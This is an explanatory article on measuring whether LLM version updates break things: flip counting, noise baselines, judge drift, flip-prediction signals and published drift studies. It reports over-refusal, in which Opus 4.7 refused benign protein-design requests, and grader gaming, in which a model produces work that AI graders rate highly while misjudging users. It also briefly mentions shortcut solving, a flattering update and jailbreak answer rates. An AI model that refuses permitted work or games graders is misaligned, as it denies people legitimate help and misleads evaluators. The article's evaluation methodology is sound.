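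The test ignores the 830 items on which the versions agree, because they don't show which version is better. Comparing the versions item by item is also much more sensitive than comparing two separate averages. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated the thresholds for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a typical pair of models, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the tester compares only the averages, about 8 points if the tester pairs the answers, and between 2 and 4 points if the tester also averages many attempts at each problem.

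McNemar's test doesn't show that an update is safe to install. With 60 negative and 60 positive flips, the statistic would be zero even though 120 cases had changed. The test also gives a misspelt greeting the same weight as a wrong drug dose, so someone still has to read the 60 broken cases. It assumes that items are independent, but six rewordings of one question are closer to one item than to six, so counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

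### How many flips happen with no update

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again, so the update doesn't cause every flip. If a model gets an item right with probability $p$, the chance that it is right on one run and wrong on the next is $p(1-p)$. For an item it gets right half the time, that is 25%. A developer who ran the old version twice on 100 such items would see about 25 negative flips and 25 positive ones.

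Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most likely token, reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 9% with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The variation usually comes from tiny numerical differences that depend on the chips and on how many requests the server handles together. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these differences hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but considerably affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that reasoning models are more susceptible because an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought.

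Some providers don't let developers set the temperature for certain models, such as GPT-5. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5 with the same setup on 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. A steady average can therefore hide random changes in individual results as well as real ones.

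The developer can measure the noise by running the old version on the test set at least twice, with the same settings, and counting the flips between runs. Five runs are better, because they give ten pairs to compare and show how much the count varies. If comparing the old version with itself typically gives 25 negative flips, and never more than 33, the 60 flips after the update are well above the noise. Subtracting 25 from 60 gives only a rough idea of how many cases the update broke, because the new version has borderline items of its own, so it is sensible to compare the new version with itself as well.

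In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) put the same questions twice to each of 40 model configurations and measured how often the answers were acceptable, a check Kaplan calls a null test. On one set of questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, though nothing had changed. A 3-point drop on that set after an update would have been little evidence of a real change.

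This baseline shows how many flips to expect from chance. To tell which flips those are, the developer has to run each item several times. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 questions, ten times each. An item that falls from nine correct answers out of ten to two has almost certainly changed, while a fall from six to five could easily be chance. Cacioli then checked how well a single run at temperature 0 identified the changed items. Of the 329 flips in that run, 83 (25%) were on items with no reliable change, and the run missed 179 of the 425 items (42%) that had reliably changed. Running every item ten times takes a lot of compute, but Cacioli estimates that three runs give fairly reliable results.

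In an earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), Kaplan warned against treating "not significantly different" as "equivalent". If 100 items produce six negative and six positive flips, the measured change is zero, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −5.7 to +5.7 points, so a developer who cannot accept a two-point loss hasn't ruled one out. It is better to choose the largest acceptable change beforehand and call the versions equivalent only if the whole interval lies within it.

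### When the grader makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that answers are graded correctly, which is hard for free text. Grading mistakes create false flips. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers at random. Among the 740 items that both versions get right in the example, these mistakes would produce about 15 negative flips that never happened, a quarter as many as the real 60.

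The simplest grader accepts only an exact match with a reference answer. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, many of them paraphrases, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepted any reply containing the reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. These errors matter most when an update changes the model's style. If the new version writes "about twelve euros" where the old one wrote "€12", exact matching wrongly records a loss of ability.

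Formatting can affect scores even on multiple-choice tests. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, found that its grader marked correct choices wrong because of formatting, and that GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer. The revised grader accepts the letter, the text of the option or both. *SleuthBench* (2026), a test of data analysis, likewise accepts a right answer even if the model adds an explanation it was told to leave out. But *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts an answer as wrong if the software can't extract it, on the grounds that following the format is partly a test of the model. Both rules are defensible, and a developer comparing versions can apply both to each version's stored answers. If the new version scores lower only under the strict rule, it has probably changed its format rather than lost knowledge.

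Many teams now use another language model as the judge. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits 486,620 gradings by one pinned judge and finds open-ended answers harder to grade than multiple choice, partly because models mention several candidates without settling on one. A judge can also grade the same answer differently on different runs, though this may be a small problem if the question is simple. Kaplan's judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies, and most of the noise came from the models under test. Kaplan could therefore gain more precision by adding questions than by finding a better judge.

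### When the judge is updated too

The judge is also a deployed model, and its provider may replace it between testing of the old version and testing of the new one. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer judges. In all five, the newer judge was stricter or more lenient than its predecessor, by up to 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. A school that changed judges between two terms could mistake this difference for a change in its pupils' writing. Sunkavalli also lost access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through the study, when its provider restricted it as a legacy model.

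A shift in a judge's strictness is fairly easy to correct, but judges can change in worse ways. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was somewhat more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal. The average score would have shown only that the new Mistral judge was more lenient. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating the scores if only the strictness has changed, rescoring the old answers if the ranking has changed, and rejecting the new judge if it no longer distinguishes good work from bad.

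In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-scored answers to tell whether the judge or the product has changed. Because the answers stay the same, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. Sunkavalli found that rescoring 20 fixed essays revealed four of five changes to the judge.

The safest way to compare two versions is to store the answers of both and have one pinned judge score them in the same session, with the version labels hidden. Any constant bias in the judge then largely cancels out, but a bias that depends on something the update changed does not. For example, a judge that scores long answers higher will favour a wordier version. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can drift away from human opinion when the material it scores changes, as it may with a new version's answers. Someone should therefore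 check a sample of the judge's decisions on those answers, even if an earlier check on the old version went well.

### Capability and behaviour

An update can change what a model can do, or only what it tends to do. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to early claims that GPT-4 had declined, calls the first capability and the second behaviour. For example, a model that can solve an equation may refuse to, or may give the answer in a form the grader rejects. The post attributes capabilities mainly to pre-training and says fine-tuning heavily affects behaviour. That division is less clear now that post-training alone can raise a mathematics score by 20 points, as it did for DeepSeek's V3-0324, but distinguishing capability from behaviour is still useful for testing.

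To measure capability, a tester gives the model a good chance to succeed by writing clear instructions, allowing enough room to reason and accepting a correct answer in any form. To measure behaviour, the tester sends the prompts and settings that the real application uses and records the responses.

| Behaviour | How to score it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Have a classifier label each reply as a refusal or not, and count harmful and harmless requests separately | Combining both kinds of request in one refusal rate |
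| Length | Count tokens per reply and compare the versions prompt by prompt | Relying on one reply per prompt |
| Tone | Have people or a judge rate replies against a written scale, or choose between two unlabelled replies | Using a judge that favours longer replies |
| Format | Run the application's own parser and count failures | Using a more forgiving parser than the application does |
| Tool use | Check the recorded calls for the right tool and valid inputs, then check the final result | Accepting only one order of steps when several would work |

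Refusals are among the easier behaviours to score automatically. Kaplan's classifier matched reviewers' judgments on 71 of 72 replies to harmful requests. For subtler changes, Kaplan added a judge that rated replies from 1 to 7, because a yes-or-no label can miss a reply that is still acceptable but worse than before.

All of these scores also need a baseline for how much one version's replies vary from run to run. In an example from *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same prompt five times, and the first three replies were 442, 409 and 368 words long. A developer who saw only the first and third might well conclude that an update had shortened answers by a sixth.

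A test's settings can affect its results as much as its questions do. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its replies to questions about seeking more power or resources for itself were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than the copy did. Developers often reduce reasoning to save money, so a test with full reasoning may miss a change that their users will see.

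### Predicting which cases will break

Testing every case on both versions takes time and money, so it would help to know in advance which cases an update will break. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs. They studied five updates within families of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between December 2023 and April 2025. They used MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). The table gives negative flips as a percentage of the items the old version got right.

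| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

Average accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons, but all 30 had negative flips. The negative flip rates probably overstate the damage, because Sheng and Lu ran each version once, at temperature 0, and did not subtract a noise baseline. The GPQA rates are especially doubtful because the models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of the old versions' right answers were probably lucky.

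Sheng and Lu tried seven kinds of signal. Three of them need only one version of the model, and the other four compare both.

| Signal | What it measures | Versions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability of the chosen option, or the average log probability of the tokens in a longer answer | One |
| Logit margin | Gap between the raw scores of the top two options | One |
| Attention entropy | How widely the model's last layer spreads its attention over the input | One |
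| Output divergence | Difference between the versions' probabilities for the answer options | Both |
| Likelihood drift | Difference between the probabilities the versions assign to the same written answer | Both |
| Token divergence | Difference between the versions' probabilities for the 50 likeliest next tokens, averaged over an answer | Both |
| Representation drift | Difference between the versions' internal states on the same text | Both |

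Likelihood drift, for instance, can use the new version's answer, $y_{\text{new}}$. Both versions score that answer token by token, and the signal is

$$\Delta = \text{NLL}_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{new}}) - \text{NLL}_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{new}}),$$

where NLL is the average negative log probability per token. A large positive value means that the old version would have been much less likely to write this answer.

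Sheng and Lu scored the signals by AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen item that stayed right. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. They started with the new version's confidence, which takes little computation, and measured how much each other signal added to it. They tested every prediction on items they had not used to fit it.

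On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and the other single-version signals added little. Output divergence scored almost perfectly, but only because any change from a right answer is a negative flip when a question has just one right option. Confidence was usually enough on the fairly simple mathematics problems in GSM8K. On the harder MATH set, likelihood drift and token divergence added useful information for three of the five updates. These two signals helped most often with programming, where a model can write fluent, confident code that fails its tests.

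No signal worked in every case. For the Gemma update on HumanEval, the new version's confidence scored 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. Token divergence greatly improved the prediction there, but that result is based on 17 negative flips among 67 items. Combining several cross-version signals rarely did better than using the best one alone. A sixth comparison, between Llama 2 and the much stronger Llama 3, gave less precise results because Llama 2 answered few items correctly, so few negative flips were possible.

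Low confidence in the old version helped predict which multiple-choice answers would flip after an update, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro. On the programming tasks in HumanEval, the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.64, which is close to guessing. A developer who tests only the programming tasks where the old version had low confidence would miss many of the failures.

Prediction also gets harder in live use, where nobody knows whether the old answer was right. When Sheng and Lu included all the MMLU-Pro questions, the AUROC of the new version's confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong. The AUROC of likelihood drift fell less in some cases, such as the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on HumanEval, where it went from 0.80 to 0.76.

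Finally, Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of items back to the old version, in three combinations of update and test. The best signal in each caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips, compared with about 10% for a random choice. But this also discards the new version's answer when it was the better one. Of the three cross-version signals they tried, only the one for Gemma on HumanEval gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three problems. They picked the signals after seeing the results, so a developer choosing one beforehand would probably do worse.

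These were small models without a reasoning phase, and larger ones may behave differently. Developers who use closed models can't calculate most of the signals, because providers don't expose the necessary internal data. The cross-version signals require running both versions, and a developer who has done that can compare the answers directly. If the endpoint returns log probabilities, developers can use the new version's confidence to help decide which multiple-choice answers a person should check first. For anything more complicated, the dependable way to find out whether an important case will break is to run it on the new version before switching.

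## What comparisons of successive versions have found

In July 2023, a study seemed to confirm many ChatGPT users' suspicion that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT. The first draft covered four tasks, and a revised version covered eight. The researchers sent each question as a plain user message with the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation.

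| Task | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Count the "happy numbers" in a range (500 questions) | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Write code that passes its tests (50 problems) | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Answer questions by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% → 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% → 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
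| Visual puzzles (467) | Up 2 points, to 27.4% | Up 2 points, to 12.2% |
| Share of sensitive questions answered (100) | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Share of opinion-survey questions answered (1,506) | 97.6% → 22.1% | Up 2 points |

The two models often changed in opposite directions. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was improving.

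Individual answers also changed even where average results hardly did. GPT-3.5's score on the medical exam fell by less than a point, but 27.9% of its answers were different in June. On the opinion survey, 27% of its answers changed between versions. Two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% of answers (March) or 7.0% (June), so chance explains little of that change.

### Why the prime-number result changed

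The first draft reported a much steeper fall in accuracy on prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4% for GPT-4, while GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The test used 500 different numbers. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months...*, a Fortune article, mistakenly described these as the results of asking many times about one number, 17077, which was only an example.

In the AI Snake Oil post, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that all 500 test numbers were prime. A model that always answers "prime" gets 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" (not prime) gets 0%, even if neither can do any arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor tried the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 switched the other way. They concluded that all four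 versions were about equally bad at the task.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own to the test, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. If the models did as well on the primes as they had in the first draft, the new totals imply the following scores on the composites.

| Version | Primes right | Composites right (implied) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
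| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 91.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

The fall from 97.6% to 2.4% was therefore mostly a change in GPT-4's default answer.

The March version's 70% on composites seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it almost always answered "prime". The results probably differ because the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. A model that answered "composite" only for numbers ending in an even digit or a 5 would score about 67% on the first set and 0% on the second, close to the March version's results.

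The teams also disagreed about the March version's written reasoning. Chen and colleagues read eight answers and judged the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model typically listed the possible divisors and then simply asserted that none divided the number evenly. Some of its answers do show attempts at division, including one that divided 4323 by 3 and wrongly found a remainder.

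### Lost ability or changed behaviour

The happy-number task is better evidence about GPT-4's reasoning because the answer is a count rather than a yes or no. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 leads to 10 and then 1. Chen and colleagues ran both number tasks with and without an instruction to think step by step.

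| GPT-4 version | Primes, answer only | Primes, step by step | Happy numbers, answer only | Happy numbers, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 59.6% | 84.0% | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June | 51.0% | 51.1% | 32.0% | 35.2% |

When asked only for an answer, the June version did slightly better than the March version at counting happy numbers. When asked to think step by step, the March version wrote about 2,160 characters on average and the June version wrote 10. The June version had stopped following the instruction, so it lost the benefit of working the problem out. This looks like a change in behaviour, but showing that the ability was still there would have required a prompt that made the June version write out its reasoning, and Chen and colleagues don't report trying other wordings.

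The evidence is much clearer for code. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, which display code neatly in a chat window but are not valid Python. The study's first draft counted these programs as failures. In *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a recount of the 50 problems. The March version had solved 26, while the June version solved 5 as written and 35 with the marks removed. The revised study reports the same result, a rise from 52% to 70%. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. A developer whose software ran the output directly would still have seen failures rise from 24 in 50 to 45 in 50.

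Formatting also explains part of GPT-4's largest gain. The Wikipedia task used LangChain, a software framework that requires the model to write each step in a fixed format. In an example from the study, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, so LangChain returned an error.

Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, and tested this separately. One instruction was to answer yes or no in square brackets, and GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but failed because it capitalised the answer. The drop on another instruction was more worrying. Told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in response to sensitive questions, GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

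The change in refusals was partly an improvement. The March version of GPT-4 answered 78% of the sensitive questions when given a well-known jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's restrictions, while the June version answered 31%. But the June version's refusals were shorter and explained less.

The revision answered both main objections. Its claim that GPT-4's behaviour had changed a lot is well supported, but the popular reading that GPT-4 had become less intelligent is not. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that changes in behaviour could do real damage, because people build their work around prompts that suit a particular version.

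### Toxicity detection with five versions of GPT-3.5

After an update, a prompt that a developer spent weeks improving may work less well than another prompt. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested this with five models from the GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023. The models labelled 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as toxic or non-toxic. The four prompts were a short instruction, the same instruction placed after the text, a detailed description of toxicity, and the short instruction with two examples. The table gives accuracy on the comments.

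| Model, oldest first | Short | Short, after text | Detailed | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `text-davinci-002` | 80.3% | 58.7% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| `text-davinci-003` | 86.2% | 81.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0301` | 76.7% | 74.3% | 91.5% | 73.3% |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613` | 67.1% | 74.5% | 92.8% | 77.4% |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` | 68.8% | 51.8% | 73.3% | 82.0% |

The detailed prompt worked best on the first four models, but on the fifth it scored 8.7 points lower than the prompt with examples. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots (`0301` and `0613`), the short prompt lost 9.6 points while the prompt with examples gained 4.1. Developers who used the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` got that update without asking for it. Across all ten pairs of older and newer models, accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons.

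High accuracy on the comments mostly means few false alarms, because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that labelled everything non-toxic would score 95.9%, more than any model in the table. The update from `text-davinci-002` to `text-davinci-003` raised accuracy on the comments by 11.8 points on average but lowered it by 16.8 points on the GitHub discussions, 74 of which were toxic out of 174. Both changes may have occurred because the newer model was less likely to label any text toxic. Ma and colleagues suggest that the cause was a new training method, which is compatible with this explanation.

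Ma and colleagues argue that ordinary regression testing doesn't work well for language models. In conventional software, one failed test usually means a new bug. In their study, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong in an update, so about 100 of 1,000 such tests would fail each time. They recommend grouping the cases into "slices" and raising an alarm only if accuracy on a slice falls by more than a set amount. One example of a slice is discussions in which someone attacked the code, which made up 21.6% of the toxic GitHub discussions but 33.3% of the newly misjudged ones.

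They also recommend using statistical tests that allow for variation between runs, and recording the version of the prompt as well as the model, because a result depends on both. Their approach suits classification, where some errors are inevitable, but an average over a slice can still hide a single dangerous error.

### Newer models are uneven too

Comparisons of models newer than these GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions have found the same unevenness. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026) tested 23 model versions from six product lines. Each version graded how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted how often its grade exactly matched a human's. They used the same two prompts throughout. UMBRELA asks for the grade directly, and EXAM first asks how well the passage answers a list of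 narrower questions. The table gives results for one of their two datasets.

| Update | Matches with UMBRELA | Matches with EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | 42.7% → 47.6% | 44.8% → 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 47.6% → 46.7% | 52.2% → 52.3% |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5 mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| GPT-5 nano → GPT-5.4 nano | 41.0% → 51.1% | 44.2% → 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3-8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
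| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% → 36.1% | 15.2% → 56.4% |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | 23.0% → 35.9% | 14.1% → 31.1% |

The move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini made results much worse with the UMBRELA prompt and better with the other. Much of the loss with UMBRELA probably came from a change in how the model used the grading scale. The correlation with human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, but the average error rose from 0.56 to 0.82 of a grade. So GPT-5 mini still put the passages in a broadly similar order, and a developer could probably recover some of the loss by adjusting the prompt or the scale.

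Yu and colleagues write that this update lost over a quarter (28.0%) of the older model's correct judgments, which seems to be an understatement. Across both datasets, the share of exact matches fell by about 21 points, from roughly 58% to 37%. Losing 28% of the older model's correct judgments would lower that share by only about 16 points, so the figure must be a share of all judgments. GPT-5 mini therefore got nearly half of the older model's correct judgments wrong. By the same measure, the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3% with UMBRELA, which suggests that small updates within a generation can be fairly safe.

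To find out why the Gemini Flash models lost correct judgments, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new reasoning. It attributed 18.3% of the losses with EXAM to the new model giving a grade that contradicted its own sound reasoning. The researchers checked 50 cases by hand, but this breakdown is still less reliable than the accuracy figures because Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models being tested.

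Accuracy scores also do not always show changes in how a model reaches its answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines whether models solve science problems properly or find a shortcut to the answer. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose and shortcuts became less common. Claude Opus improved in both respects up to version 4.7, but Opus 4.8 was less accurate and took more shortcuts than 4.7.

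*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three Llama models with 70 billion parameters and found that the newest was the worst at reproducing patterns in human survey answers. The comparison used only 14 test pairs, so the exact ranking means little, but the results showed no sign of steady improvement from version to version.

### Refusals can change abruptly

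One of the clearest changes between recent versions is in how Claude Opus handles biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 141 protein-design requests to Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, five times each. The requests came in matched sets of three that differed mainly in the target protein. In one set, one request asked for a molecule that binds to a human protein, another for one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third for one that binds to a bacterial toxin.

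| Type of target | Opus 4.5 refused | Opus 4.6 refused | Opus 4.7 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use (could help make a weapon) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. They disagreed in six of 703 matched trials, three in each direction, which also shows that chance had little effect on the results. Opus 4.7 refused in 112 trials where Opus 4.6 had complied, and complied in one where Opus 4.6 had refused. The older versions already refused every dual-use request, as well as all 15 requests in a separate set that any safe model should refuse, so on this test the update to Opus 4.7 made ordinary research harder without stopping any additional dangerous requests.

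Weidener and colleagues think a filter, rather than the model's weights, may be producing the refusals from Anthropic's models, because judges assigned the same reason, safety policy, to 99.8% of them. Whatever the cause, a refusal can stop a biologist's automated pipeline halfway.

Newer versions can refuse more or less often than their predecessors. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a comparison of eight releases, found substantially fewer refusals in the newer GPT and Claude models and more in the newer Qwen model. It also rated how harmful each answer was and counted refusals as harmless, so a version that refuses less can score as more harmful even if the answers it does give are no worse.

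There is also some evidence of stability. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that the rate of unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6% in Llama 2 to 8.6% in Llama 3.1, and that differences between model families were larger than those within them. But these were small open-weight models, with few generations in each family. The Opus results show that the behavior of earlier models in a family does not reliably predict that of the next release.

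### Recent flagship models

The evidence on the newest models is mostly general benchmarks and early impressions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra on an index that combines many tests, and GPT-6.2 Sol two points above GPT-6.1 Sol. These independent measurements support the claim in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models deliver better results on demanding tasks.

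Most of the direct comparison between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 comes from Anthropic, which sells both models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises output up to 30% faster, a lower price and clearer communication.

Comparing Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 by their index scores from different months gives the wrong answer, because the scale evidently changed. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in September, gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points and Fable 5.1 66. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 65, one point below Fable 5.1's September score, but GPT-6 Astra's score had fallen to about 57. If Fable 5.1's score shifted by the same amount, it would have been about 62 in November, three points below Fable 5.2's.

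### When users say a new version is worse

GPT-6.2 Astra drew several harsh reviews despite its higher scores, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable eight minutes after its release, so he must have either had early access or used it very little. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found it very unstable and odd.

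*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports mostly negative feedback and suggests how the scores and the complaints could both be right. Mowshowitz thinks the model can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing work an AI grader will rate highly. If so, some of the qualities that raise its scores could also annoy its users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly conceded the point at launch, saying the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

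User reports and benchmark results can also differ because they cover different tasks. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (July 2026) complained that Claude had become preachy and too quick to refuse questions about religion and requests for fiction. Grush had the fewest problems with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and more with newer models such as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Weidener and colleagues had found Opus 4.7 far stricter than 4.6 when they asked about proteins. Both accounts can be accurate, since Grush was using the models to write stories.

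Grush's main example shows how much chance can affect a personal impression. Claude refused to help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history. When Grush sent the same prompts to the same model in a new conversation, it went along with the idea. In a poll in Grush's article, half of the 168 votes were for having at least some trouble with Claude pushing back, and 39% were for having none. The poll was not a random sample, because it reached readers who had clicked on an article about Claude getting worse.

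Expectations change too. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined and thought people were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. Reviews of Fable 5.1 provide a small example of changing expectations. In September, Parrott and Shipper (2026) called it fast in *Vibe Check*, having found Fable 5 slow and hard to understand. By November, Mowshowitz (2026) called Fable 5.1 slow compared with its successor in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

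Complaints are still worth investigating. Users were right about the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, and the developers whose programs stopped working in June 2023 had a real problem even though GPT-4 was writing better code. A complaint is most useful when it names a specific change and includes the prompt, so that other people can run it several times on both versions. For example, "It ignores my instruction to return only code" is much easier to test than "it got dumber."

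## Training and releasing an update without breaking what worked

When a provider trains a model to do one thing better, other behaviour usually changes too, because the same weights produce all of it. A language model has no separate part for arithmetic that a developer could leave alone while making the replies friendlier.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recorded an extreme case in *FlipGuard*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on good answers, then trained it further on pairs of answers labelled better and worse. They tried two common methods: Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs directly, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a second model scores the answers.

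| Test | Before | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.0% | 63.9% | 51.5% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 62.5% | 72.7% | 63.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.0% | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.9% | 5.5% | 34.6% |

After DPO, the model solved about 6% of school mathematics problems, down from about 40%, but its average score across all six tests in the study only fell from 60.5% to 58.6%.

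The DPO formula suggests how this can happen. For a question with a better answer $y_c$ and a worse answer $y_r$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability a model gives to an answer, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two terms matters. If the better answer becomes half as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely, the gap has grown and the formula counts this as progress, although the model is now less likely to write the good answer. Zhu and colleagues point to earlier work that avoided the collapse in mathematics by keeping the probability of the better answers high, which fits this explanation.

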